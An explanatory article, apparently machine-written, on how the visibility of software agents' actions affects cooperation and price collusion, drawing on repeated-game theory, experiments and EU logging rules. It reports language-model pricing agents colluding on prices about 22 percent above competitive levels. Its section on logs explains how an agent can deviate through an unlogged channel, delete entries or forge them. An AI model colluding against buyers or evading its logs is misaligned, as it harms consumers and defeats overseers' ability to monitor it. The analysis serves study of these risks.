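# Transparency of machine actions and its effects on cooperation and collusion

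## Repeated dealings, monitoring and collusion

The transparency of machine actions is the degree to which others can see what software has done. It matters most for software agents, programs that act for a person or a firm without asking for approval at every step. Such a program may book a delivery slot, buy computing time or set a price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of AI pricing. Delta Airlines has announced that it uses generative AI to set part of its domestic ticket prices, and the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop.

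Agents usually keep logs, which are records of what they did and when, and an agent that can read another's log can react to what the other did. This helps two agents keep a useful bargain, because neither can break it unnoticed, but it also helps two sellers' pricing agents keep prices high for the same reason. Economists worked out this logic for people and firms in the theory of repeated games, long before such agents existed.

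### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The theory starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two parties who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two firms' agents, A and B, have agreed to process each other's data requests. Processing lowers the payoff of the agent that does the work by 1 unit and raises the other's by 3. Each agent decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to do its share (cooperate) or let the other's requests lapse (deviate). A deviation here always means breaking agreed or expected conduct for an immediate gain. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

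| | B cooperates | B deviates |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A deviates** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by deviating, getting 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if B deviates. B is in the same position. If they meet only once, both deviate and each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual deviation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

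### Repetition and the discount factor

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. One party's choice today can change what another does tomorrow, so each has to weigh a gain now against a loss later.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to the current one. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain that one euro in the next period is worth δ euros today, and that a firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per period has δ = 1/(1+R). The risk that the dealings will end also lowers δ. In a laboratory experiment in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015), a computer ended the game after each round with a probability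 of 0.1, which gave the players a discount factor of 0.9. For software that deals every few seconds, the interest between rounds is negligible, so δ is roughly the probability of another round. It is near 0 for two agents that meet once on an open marketplace and near 1 for two that settle invoices with each other all year.

Now let both agents follow a trigger strategy: cooperate until you see a deviation, then stop cooperating. In its harshest form, the grim trigger, the stop is for good. Suppose also that each agent sees exactly what the other did. An agent that keeps cooperating gets

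2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that deviates gets 3 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore worth keeping up if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, if δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

The numerator is the one-time gain from deviating, and the denominator is the difference between the deviator's payoff in that round and its payoff in each round of punishment. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20 and deviation is worth 3. At δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth about 2.67, less than the 3 from deviating, so it fails in the first round. The condition is the same in every round because the game ahead is always the same. It is easy to meet, since the threshold δ of 1/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 200 percent per round.

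A threat of this kind works only if the parties would carry it out. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation must reduce the deviator's payoff enough to deter deviation, and it must be in the retaliators' own interest once the deviation has happened. The grim trigger meets the second condition here because, once B expects A to deviate for ever, B's best reply is also to deviate, for a payoff of 0 instead of −1.

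The −1 does not appear in the threshold, but it affects whether A should start cooperating when A is unsure what B will do. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to follow the trigger strategy or to always deviate. If A starts by cooperating, it gets 2/(1 − δ) in the first case and loses 1 once in the second. If A always deviates, it gets 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. A should therefore cooperate only if δ is at least 1/2, so doubt about B raises the patience that cooperation needs.

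A known last round is a worse problem, because neither player then has a future to protect and both deviate. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they gain nothing from cooperating there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even so, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that anecdotes and experiments both suggest people often cooperate when the number of rounds is fixed but large. One explanation is that players are not quite sure what the other side wants or can do, which gives each of them a reason to protect their reputation.

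### What the folk theorems promise

Folk theorems extend this reasoning beyond a single table. They are so called because game theorists took the idea for granted before anyone published a proof. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the single game would, by returning to that equilibrium for good after a deviation. Fudenberg and Maskin lowered this threshold to the minimax payoff, which is the least to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Two patient players can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs above the minimax level. With more players, the theorem needs a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. In the table above, an agent that always deviates never gets less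 than 0, so the minimax payoff equals the payoff from mutual deviation and Friedman's threat is enough.

Repeated play can also sustain lopsided bargains. Suppose A and B alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which only B does. A then averages 2.5 a round and B averages 0.5. B still does better than with no bargain, and under the grim trigger B will keep to it if δ is at least about 0.77.

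Permanent deviation by both sides remains an equilibrium at every δ, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not yet predict which of the possible equilibria will emerge. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, many subjects failed to cooperate even though δ was 0.9 and the threshold was about 0.26. When players could see each other's past choices exactly, 65 percent of them cooperated in the first round of the last four games of a session, and the cooperation rate over all rounds of those games was 46 percent.

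### Perfect, public and private monitoring

So far, each agent has seen everything the other did. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, list patience and monitoring as the two things long-run cooperation needs. Monitoring is necessary because future play has to depend on present behaviour, which is impossible if nobody observes it. Game theorists distinguish three kinds of monitoring.

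Under perfect monitoring, every party sees exactly what every other party did. Two agents have perfect monitoring if they keep a complete and accurate log of their actions that both can read.

Under public monitoring, all parties see the same, possibly noisy, signal of what was done. For example, a trade association may publish the industry's total sales every month. All the sellers see the same figure, but a fall in it may mean that one of them cut its price or only that demand fell.

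Under private monitoring, each party sees a signal that the others cannot see. The standard example is secret price-cutting, which Kandori (2001) mentions in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*. A seller who cannot observe its rivals' prices has to infer a cut from its own sales, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*. If seller A has a bad month and suspects seller B of cutting its price, B does not know about A's bad month, so the two also lack a common record from which both could tell whether the bargain is still on.

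### The same table with two sellers

The same game can describe two shops, A and B, that sell similar goods, or the pricing agents of those shops. Cooperating now means holding a high price, deviating means cutting it, and the payoffs stay the same, measured relative to profits under ordinary competition. If both shops hold the high price, each gains 2. If one undercuts the other, it takes many of the other's customers and gains 3, while the other loses 1. If both cut, they return to ordinary competition and each gains 0. As before, two sellers who watch each other's prices can keep them high if δ is at least 1/3.

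The threshold depends on market conditions, such as the number of firms. In the base case of Ivaldi and colleagues' 2003 report, two firms sell an identical product at the same cost, and buyers choose the cheaper seller. A firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market and doubles its profit for one round, after which competition drives profits to zero. The same fraction is now (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 0), or 1/2. With n firms it becomes 1 − 1/n, because each firm has a smaller share of the high-price profit to lose and more customers to gain. Three firms therefore need a δ of at least 2/3. At a δ of 0.6, two firms could hold even the monopoly price, while three would end up selling at cost.

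Keppo and colleagues use the same structure for two sellers of somewhat different goods, with payoffs in the same order as in the table: undercutting pays best, then keeping the price high together, then ordinary competition, and a seller whose rival undercuts it does worst. They then tested pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, and set each agent's patience through its written instructions. Two patient agents settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level, while two agents that cared only about the present priced at roughly that level. The pattern fits the theory, although Keppo and colleagues stress that their experiments do not identify how the models arrive at their prices. The agents may have behaved as the theory predicts without working out a threshold.

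Collusion is cooperation among some parties that harms others, and in the cases that matter here it is mostly sellers keeping prices high. The buyers are not players, so their losses appear in none of the four cells of the payoff table. The calculation of δ ≥ 1/3 therefore leaves those losses out, and the sellers have no reason to take them into account. In the data-request example, the agents each gained 2 from work they did for one another, whereas the two shops each gain 2 from buyers paying higher prices, and some buyers who would have bought at the lower price go without.

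Parties to tacit collusion sustain it by watching and reacting to each other, without an agreement and without needing to meet or exchange messages. Ivaldi and colleagues thought that "tacit coordination" might be a better legal term, since the conduct need not involve collusion in the legal sense. The usual sign of tacit collusion is a supracompetitive price, meaning one above what sellers would charge if they met in the market only once. When products differ, as in the model of Keppo and colleagues, even sellers who meet only once charge more than the cost of production, and only the amount above their one-time price counts as supracompetitive.

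### More information, and for whom

More information can make collusion easier or harder. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) separates three effects. More information makes deviations easier to detect (the monitoring effect) and helps a group fit its joint plan to current conditions (the coordination effect), but it also helps a single member plan a more profitable deviation (the deviation effect). Only the monitoring effect applies in the table above, because payoffs and expected conduct are the same in every round. The other two also matter in real markets, where conditions vary from month to month.

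Transparency also depends on two separate choices: what is visible and who can see it. What is visible may be every action, a monthly total or a figure that is sometimes wrong. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, two of the three versions of the game differed only in who saw the signals. In both, a computer turned each player's choice into a signal that was wrong one time in ten. Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, while under private monitoring each player saw only the signal about the other's choice.

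In theory, who sees the signals can matter a good deal, even when the total amount of information is the same. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) consider a neutral mediator who collects all the signals the players would otherwise have received, shows the players none of them, and privately recommends an action to each player in every round. The players can reach every equilibrium outcome with the mediator that they could reach by seeing the signals themselves, and in general they can reach others too.

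Sellers can choose to make their prices visible to customers as well as competitors. Two shops might send each other their price lists every morning, or post them where every customer can compare them. Either way, each shop can check whether the other has held its price. But only posted lists let customers find the cheaper shop and switch to it, which makes a price cut more rewarding.

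## How clearer signals make deals easier to sustain

The threshold of 1/3 holds when each agent sees exactly what the other did, but most records are less exact. Suppose agents A and B, which process each other's data requests, both receive the same status report after each round. The report is either good or bad and does not show whose requests lapsed. A deviation usually produces a bad report but sometimes produces a good one, and a network fault can produce a bad report even when both agents did their work.

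A signal's detection rate, q, is the chance of a bad report when one agent deviates. Its false alarm rate, ε, is the chance of a bad report when both cooperate. Monitoring is perfect when q = 1 and ε = 0.

### The patience that a noisy signal requires

The agents can now react only to reports, so under the grim trigger they cooperate until the first bad report and then stop permanently. As before, each agent earns 2 while both cooperate, an agent that deviates alone earns 3, and each earns 0 once they have stopped.

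Let V be the value of the deal to one agent while the deal is still running. The agent gets 2 now. With probability 1 − ε the report is good and the agent is in the same position in the next round, which is worth δV today. With probability ε the report is bad and everything after it is worth 0. Therefore

V = 2 + δ(1 − ε)V, which gives V = 2/(1 − δ(1 − ε)).

An agent that deviates once gets 3 now, but the deal survives only with probability 1 − q. Cooperating is at least as good if

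V ≥ 3 + δ(1 − q)V.

Putting in the value of V and multiplying out gives 2(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ 3(1 − δ(1 − ε)), and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q − 3ε).

Checking single deviations is enough. If no single deviation is ever profitable, no series of them can be either, because the last one in the series would have to be profitable on its own.

If the report catches every deviation and never gives a false alarm (q = 1, ε = 0), the formula gives the old threshold of 0.33. If it catches 80 percent of deviations and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of honest rounds, the agents need a δ of at least 0.43. With q = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, they need at least 0.71. With q = 0.3 and ε = 0.2, the threshold is 1, and since δ is always below 1, the agents can't sustain the deal however patient they are.

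The last case fails because even an agent so patient that it cares only about its total payoff before the deal ends gains nothing by cooperating. If it always cooperates, the deal lasts 1/0.2 = 5 rounds on average and the agent earns 2 per round, for a total of 10. If it always deviates, the deal lasts 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 rounds on average and the agent earns 3 per round, which also totals 10. Cooperation can be the better choice only if 2/ε is larger than 3/q, so a bad report has to be more than 1.5 times as likely after a deviation as after honest play.

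### What false alarms cost

A deal can be stable and still be worth much less than it would be with a clean signal. At δ = 0.9, agents with q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 are far more patient than the deal requires, but V is only about 10.5, compared with 20 under perfect monitoring. V is lower because one honest round in ten ends the deal, even though neither agent ever deviates.

Ending the deal after every bad report is needlessly harsh. The agents can instead use a random draw after each bad report to decide whether to stop or carry on. Both must see the same draw, since otherwise one might stop while the other kept working. Let φ be the probability that the draw ends the deal. The expected loss from a bad report is then P = δφV.

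A deviation gains 1 immediately and raises the chance of a bad report from ε to q. It does not pay if (q − ε)P ≥ 1, so P has to be at least 1/(q − ε). Honest agents bear the same loss whenever there is a false alarm, which happens with probability ε in every round. Their average payoff per round, (1 − δ)V, is therefore 2 − εP. The best they can do is to choose the smallest P that still deters deviation, which gives an average of

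2 − ε/(q − ε).

Any δ above the threshold is enough to reach this average. More patience does not raise the average, but it lets the agents punish less often. At δ = 0.9 with q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, φ is about 0.085, so they need to stop after only about one bad report in twelve. The table compares the two rules at δ = 0.9.

| q | ε | Average payoff if every bad report ends the deal | Best average payoff with a random draw |
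|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 (no cooperation) | 0 (no cooperation) |

The loss ε/(q − ε) equals 1/(q/ε − 1), so it depends only on q/ε, which is how many times likelier a bad report is after a deviation than after cooperation. If the agents check only half the rounds, chosen at random and announced afterwards, the probability of a bad report falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after a deviation and from 0.1 to 0.05 after cooperation. The best average payoff stays at 1.86, but the required δ rises from 0.43 to 0.61. Patient agents can therefore tolerate a signal that misses many deviations, as long as false alarms are rare.

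Part of the loss arises because the report does not show who deviated, so the only available punishment hits both agents and wastes what they could have earned together. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable payoffs above the minimax level even though the public signal is noisy. The central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different patterns of signals. The shared status report fails this test, but separate logs for A and B would pass it even if both contained errors. After a bad entry in A's log, the two could shift the bargain in B's favour for a while instead of stopping work. B's gain would make up for part of A's loss, and very patient agents could get as close as they liked to 2 each.

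### Price wars without cheating

Stopping cooperation for a fixed number of rounds after each bad report works almost as well as using a random draw. At δ = 0.9, with q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, one round is enough, and the average payoff is 1.83. With q = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the agents have to stop for four rounds, and the average payoff falls to 1.24.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, used punishments of this kind to explain price wars. In their model, several firms sell an identical product. Each chooses how much to produce, and none can see what the others produce. They can all see the market price, which drops if a firm produces more than its share or if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price and hold back their output as long as the market price stays above it. When the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to its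 Cournot output, the amount it would produce if each firm maximised its own profit given the others' output. After a fixed time they all hold back again, whatever the price did in the meantime.

A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today but makes a price war slightly more likely. The arrangement is stable when the extra profit equals the expected loss from the added risk, which is the same comparison as (q − ε)P ≥ 1 in the simpler model. Firms that want the highest profit over time aim for a price below the monopoly price in good periods, because they then need only rarer or shorter price wars.

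No firm in this model ever cheats, and each can work out that its rivals had no reason to. So when the price falls, they all know that weak demand was the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they ignored low prices, each firm would overproduce because it would face no penalty. No firm gains by sitting out a price war, because once the others have switched to the Cournot output, producing that output is its best response too.

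Economists had usually read a sudden drop in prices, followed by a recovery, as a sign that a cartel was breaking down or that established firms were fighting off a newcomer. Some concluded that authorities did not need to intervene, since competition was already ending the collusion. Green and Porter argued that in some industries recurring price wars are part of a stable cartel. Buyers pay competitive prices only during these wars. Clearer signals would make the wars rarer, so sellers would gain at buyers' expense.

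The model fits only industries where conditions are stable over time and firms can vary only their output, so they cannot single out a suspect for punishment. All firms must have the same information, except that each firm's production is known only to itself. The signal must also be imperfect, because if contracts were few and publicly announced, or firms had exact and current figures on market shares, they would spot cheating directly and never need to carry out punishments.

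Green and Porter thought that the American railway cartel of the 1880s met these conditions. They illustrate their model with an industry in which each normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a ten-week price war, and they note that Porter's estimates for rail freight were about the same. At those rates, a price war follows an average of forty normal weeks, so the cartel spends a fifth of its time at low prices. Later evidence fits the model less well. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, report that Ellison re-examined the cartel in 1994 and found that prices in normal periods were much closer to the monopoly level than earlier estimates had suggested. He also found that the punishments were too weak to deter cheating. Cheating may have set off some of the price wars, since he found evidence of secret price cuts, which do not occur in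 the model.

### Kandori's theorem

In the status-report example, moving from q = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 to q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 lowers the patience the agents need and raises the best payoff they can reach. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved a general result of this kind. When a public signal becomes more informative, the players can still sustain every payoff they could before, and they may be able to sustain new ones.

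In the statistician David Blackwell's sense, which is used here, one signal is more informative than another if someone who sees only the first can produce the second by adding random noise. For example, someone who sees a report with q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 can produce one with q = 0.5 and ε = 0.2 by changing bad reports to good about 41 percent of the time and good reports to bad about 16 percent of the time. They can do this without knowing what the agents did.

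The result follows almost directly from this definition. If players can sustain an equilibrium with the noisier signal, they can also sustain it with the clearer one. They can agree to add noise to the clearer signal with a shared random draw and react only to the result. Each player then faces the same chances of punishment as before, so deviating is no more attractive. In their paper on cartels, Sugaya and Wolitzky give the same intuition for firms that see a better public signal.

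Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this way, such as a cautious report with q = 0.5 and ε = 0.05 and a sensitive one with q = 0.9 and ε = 0.3. Adding noise to either cannot produce the other, so Kandori's theorem does not apply. Cooperation requires slightly less patience with the sensitive report (a threshold of 0.53 compared with 0.54), but the best average payoff is much higher with the cautious one (1.89 compared with 1.5) because it causes fewer needless punishments.

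One of the theorem's two important restrictions is that all players must see the same signal. If a firm receives information that its rivals do not see, they cannot make it act only on a noisier version. The firm might use the extra detail to choose a good moment to deviate, so the argument from added noise fails, as Sugaya and Wolitzky point out.

The other restriction is that players base their behaviour only on the public signal. A player also knows its own past actions. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, showed that players can sometimes use a public signal better by combining it with those actions, and constructed such strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The equilibria the theorem covers are therefore not always the best available, even when everyone sees the same signal. The known cases in which better information makes cooperation harder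 fall outside these restrictions.

### People playing with noisy signals

Kandori's theorem concerns the payoffs that players could sustain, but people may reach only some of them, or none. Aoyagi and Fréchette tested this with 240 people, mostly Ohio State University students, who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for money. Each player got 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both deviated. If only one deviated, that player got 28 and the other got 15. The discount factor was again 0.9, above the 0.25 needed to sustain cooperation under perfect monitoring.

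After each round, both players saw the same number, a base value plus a random error, instead of each other's choices. The base value was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had deviated and 16 if both had. The experimenters varied the average size of the error between groups, from 0 to 10. Players learned their points only at the end of a game, so they could not use them to work out what their partner had done. In one control group, the pairs stayed together but saw no signal. In the other, players saw exactly what their partner had done but met a new partner in every round.

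Aoyagi and Fréchette scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff from constant mutual deviation and 1 is the payoff from constant mutual cooperation. A round in which only one player cooperates counts as 0.61 on average. They left out each group's first games, when the players were still learning.

| Version | Highest equilibrium payoff in theory | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No error (perfect monitoring) | 1 | 0.845 |
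| Average error 1 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| Average error 4 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| Average error 10 | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.270 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.418 |

The theoretical figures follow from the same reasoning as the status report example. If the players treat a number below some low cutoff as bad news, q/ε is about 7.4 when the average error is 1, 1.65 when it is 4 and 1.22 when it is 10. With these payoffs the ratio has to exceed (28 − 16)/(25 − 16), or 1.33, so at an average error of 10 no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. For the two smaller errors, the formula for the best average payoff gives 0.948 and 0.486, the same maxima that Aoyagi and Fréchette calculated. Lowering the cutoff makes punishment rarer, as the random draw does.

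As the theory suggests, payoffs fell with every increase in noise, and each drop was statistically significant. Average payoffs were almost identical across versions in the first game, but with experience they rose where cooperation was possible in theory and fell where it was not. By the last game, 85 percent of players in the three versions with little or moderate noise cooperated in the first round, compared with 41 percent in the others.

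Players' payoffs were lower than in the best equilibrium when there was little noise, and higher when there was a lot. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes could explain both results. Players who usually cooperate mostly err by deviating, which triggers punishments, while players who usually deviate mostly err by cooperating, which raises payoffs. Their theoretical maximum covers only equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy, but asymmetric equilibria cannot explain why the control groups also exceeded it, because the only equilibrium there gives 0. The theory also doesn't explain why people without any signal cooperated less than people who met a new partner every round.

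In most versions, the strategy that best fitted the players' choices was to cooperate whenever the latest number was above a certain value and deviate otherwise. This is simpler than the grim trigger, which the players did not use, and it allows a return to cooperation when the number recovers. Under perfect monitoring, a player cooperated again 94 percent of the time after both had cooperated, and 43 percent of the time after cooperating while the partner deviated.

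Aoyagi and colleagues later found a less clear effect of noise in an experiment where signals were wrong one time in ten. They kept the expected payoffs the same under perfect, public and private monitoring, and added the same randomness to the payoffs under perfect monitoring, so that only the information differed. In the last four games of a session, the cooperation rate over all rounds was 58 percent under public monitoring and 46 percent under both perfect and private monitoring. The difference between perfect and public monitoring was statistically significant, but the private rate did not differ reliably from either.

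People who saw a noisy public signal thus cooperated more than people who saw everything. This is consistent with Kandori's theorem, because full cooperation was an equilibrium under perfect monitoring, though the players fell far short of it. Differences in strategy probably explain much of the gap. The most common cooperative strategies under perfect monitoring punished a partner after a single deviation. With noisy signals, Aoyagi and colleagues found more lenient strategies, which wait for further bad signals before punishing, and these reduced the effect of the noise. Under public monitoring, two players who stopped cooperating for good at the first bad signal would have earned only 37 percent of the gain from full cooperation, because at least one of the two signals was wrong in 19 percent of rounds.

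Leniency also makes sense when signals are private. Suppose A sees a bad signal about B but believes B is still cooperating. B does not know what A saw, so if A retaliates, B will probably see a bad signal about A and retaliate in turn. If A lets the matter pass, cooperation will probably continue. But if A always did so, B could deviate without punishment. In theory, cooperation under private monitoring therefore requires players to randomise in finely balanced ways. Aoyagi and colleagues found it remarkable that their subjects with private monitoring cooperated as often as those with perfect monitoring.

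Experiments disagree on whether a little noise lowers cooperation. Aoyagi and Fréchette found that it did. Aoyagi and colleagues later found that it raised cooperation when signals were public, and they report that a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg and others also found a rise. The results may differ partly because a low number in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment did not show which player had deviated, while Aoyagi and colleagues gave each player a separate signal. The 1994 folk theorem for noisy signals depends on this distinction, but the two experiments also differed in their payoffs and in the form of the signals, so the comparison is only suggestive.

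People also depart from the theory by reacting more strongly to more accurate signals. In theory, a weaker signal deters only if the reaction to it is stronger. In the status-report example at δ = 0.9, the random draw has to end the deal after about one bad report in twelve if q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, but after more than one in four if q = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. Aoyagi and colleagues derive a similar prediction for their game from an equilibrium in which each player reacts only to the latest signal. A player should be about 29 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a bad signal than after a good one if signals are exact, and about 37 points less likely if they are wrong one time in ten. Their subjects instead reacted most strongly to exact information. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Matsushima and Toyama compared private signals of different accuracy in 2013 and also found that players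 with the more accurate signal responded to it more sharply, as well as cooperating more often.

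## What logs and readable code reveal about an agent

The earlier examples took the detection rate and the false alarm rate as given. For software agents, both depend on which actions the log covers, who can change it and who can read it. A log shows what an agent did in earlier rounds, while readable code can show what it will do in the current one, so code can support cooperation even between agents that meet only once.

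### Whose action the log records

Suppose A and B, the agents that process each other's data requests, each keep a log the other can read. An entry that the reader takes for a breach now counts as a bad report. As in the status-report example, the agents need a δ of at least 1/(1 + 2q − 3ε), and the best average payoff they can reach is 2 − ε/(q − ε).

A log entry helps only if the reader can tell which agent it belongs to. Suppose B is one of ten agents that its operator runs under one account, and each of the other nine lets some requests lapse in 2 percent of rounds. If A sees only the account name, an honest B appears to have deviated whenever any of the other nine does this, which happens in about 17 percent of rounds. Even if every real deviation appears in the log, the required δ rises from 0.33 to 0.40, and the best average payoff falls from 2 to 1.80.

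If B can return under a new name, the log still shows the breach, so q stays the same. But A can't punish B because it doesn't recognize the newcomer as B.

### An agent that acts outside its log

Gaps in a log do little harm if they fall at random. If a log loses one entry in five by accident, q drops to 0.8 and ε stays at 0. The agents then need a δ of 0.38, and patient agents can still earn 2 each. Gaps become a problem when an agent can choose which of its actions the log covers.

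The two shops' pricing agents are again holding a high price. Each agent publishes a log of every change to its list prices, but the log does not cover the chat window where B's agent answers customers and can hand out discount codes. If B's agent cuts the list price, A's agent reads the entry at once, so q = 1. If it hands out codes instead, the log shows no change, and the only evidence is a monthly sales figure that both shops can see. Suppose that figure looks bad in half of the months when one shop is handing out codes and in a fifth of the months when neither is. Then q = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, so the shops need a δ of at least 0.71, and their best average gain is 1.33.

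The log in this example might cover 99 percent of what B's agent does, but a deviating agent will use the channel in the other 1 percent. The relevant detection rate is therefore the one for the least visible profitable deviation, and average coverage is a poor guide to it.

Cooperation is also easier to sustain when there is less to gain from deviating through the hidden channel. If the discount codes reach only customers who use the chat, deviating gains B's shop 0.4 instead of 1, and a smaller threat can deter it. The expected loss from a bad month then has to be at least 0.4/(0.5 − 0.2), or 1.33, instead of 3.33. The required δ falls to 0.43, and the best average gain rises to 1.73. For two agents with a useful bargain, the first channels to log are therefore those where a breach would gain the most. The shops' customers benefit from the unlogged chat, because price cuts are most likely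 to appear there.

Logs can also miss failures that do not show up as single events. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes this argument about people and AI systems that work together. Logs usually record inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to other software and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for a task, or from oversight that nobody really exercised. When a person approves a payment, the log entry looks the same whether or not they read the request.

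### Altering, reading and interpreting a log

An agent that writes its own log may be able to delete an entry before anyone reads it. If deletion works 60 percent of the time, q falls to 0.4 and the required δ rises to 0.56. Patient agents can still average 2, because deletion causes no false alarms. If someone instead plants a bad entry in one honest round in ten, the best average payoff drops to 1.89 however patient the agents are, though the required δ barely changes, at 0.37.

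The agents themselves may have a motive to forge log entries. If A and B punish a bad entry in B's log by shifting their bargain in A's favour, A gains from every such entry, including any that A forged.

A common way to protect a log from tampering is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, so a reader who has kept the latest fingerprint can detect the change. Agents can also sign entries with a private cryptographic key, which lets a reader check that the holder of that key wrote them. Neither method shows that an entry was true when the agent wrote it, or that the agent recorded everything it did.

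A log that only B's operator can read is useless to A. A is equally likely to get a bad report whatever B does, so q = ε and the bargain fails at any δ. A log is also less useful if A reads it late. Suppose A can read B's log only after every tenth round and learns nothing in between. B can then collect 3 in each of ten rounds before A reacts, so cooperation requires δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/3, or a δ of at least 0.90. Each agent must also be able to check on the other. If A can read B's log but B cannot check on A, A will deviate, and because B can foresee this, the bargain does not start.

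Finally, the reader has to recognise a breach in an accurate entry. Suppose A sends B twenty requests a round, and one request in ten is faulty, so an honest B refuses two on average. If A treats any refusal as a breach, it will raise a false alarm in 88 percent of the rounds in which B is honest. If A accepts every refusal, B can refuse all twenty requests, and q is 0.

Counting refusals works better. If A treats six or more refusals in twenty requests as a breach, an honest B sets off a false alarm in about 1 percent of rounds. A B that refuses half of all requests at random is caught in 98 percent of rounds, and one that refuses a fifth is caught in only about 20 percent. If processing twenty requests lowers B's payoff by 1 unit, the large breach saves B about 0.4 and the small one about 0.1. Deterring the small breach still takes a larger expected loss for each bad report, 0.54 against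 0.41, because A catches it much less often.

### Who can read the records that exist

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems mostly according to what people use them for. Its *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

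According to the edition of *Article 12* in the collection AI Act Documents, these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Annex III includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals but not pricing ordinary goods, so most pricing agents fall outside the logging duty.

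The Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months and to give a competent authority access if it makes a reasoned request. It gives competitors and trading partners no access. The logs make the authority more likely to catch a breach of the law, but they do not affect another agent's decision about whether to keep a bargain. Article 12 also does not require an agent's log to name the other agents that agent dealt with, or to let readers detect later changes.

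Other records are designed for the parties to a deal or for everyone. An agent identifier is a name tied to a cryptographic key, so a trading partner can check that two messages came from the holder of the same key. When ten agents share one account, identifiers distinguish them only if each agent has its own key.

A signed payment mandate states what a buyer's agent may buy and on what terms, such as a maximum price. Because the terms are explicit, the buyer, the seller and the payment company can recognise a payment that breaks them, which brings q close to 1 for that kind of breach. Rival sellers don't need to see the mandate. A seller who sees a ceiling of 80 euros learns that the buyer would accept that price, which the buyer may prefer to hide.

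A public ledger is a shared record of transactions that many computers store and anyone can read. The ledger of the digital currency Bitcoin, the best-known example, shows how much money moved from one address to another, but not the names of the people or agents behind the addresses. A public ledger is hard to alter and easy to read, which helps with two of the problems described above, but it doesn't show actions taken outside it.

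An agent registry is a list that links each agent's identifier to information such as its operator and the services it offers. If the registry is public, rivals can read it. Some designs also attach a history of the agent's past conduct, which serves as a reputation.

| Record | What it shows | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Log under the EU AI Act | Events in a high-risk system | The provider and the organisation using the system; an authority on request |
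| Agent identifier | Which key a message came from | Anyone the agent deals with |
| Signed payment mandate | What the buyer authorised | The buyer, the seller and the payment company |
| Public ledger | Transactions between addresses | Everyone, including rivals |
| Public agent registry | Who operates an agent and what it offers | Everyone, including rivals |

A rival can thus learn little from the compulsory logs and a good deal from a public ledger.

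### A ledger that helps newcomers and cartels

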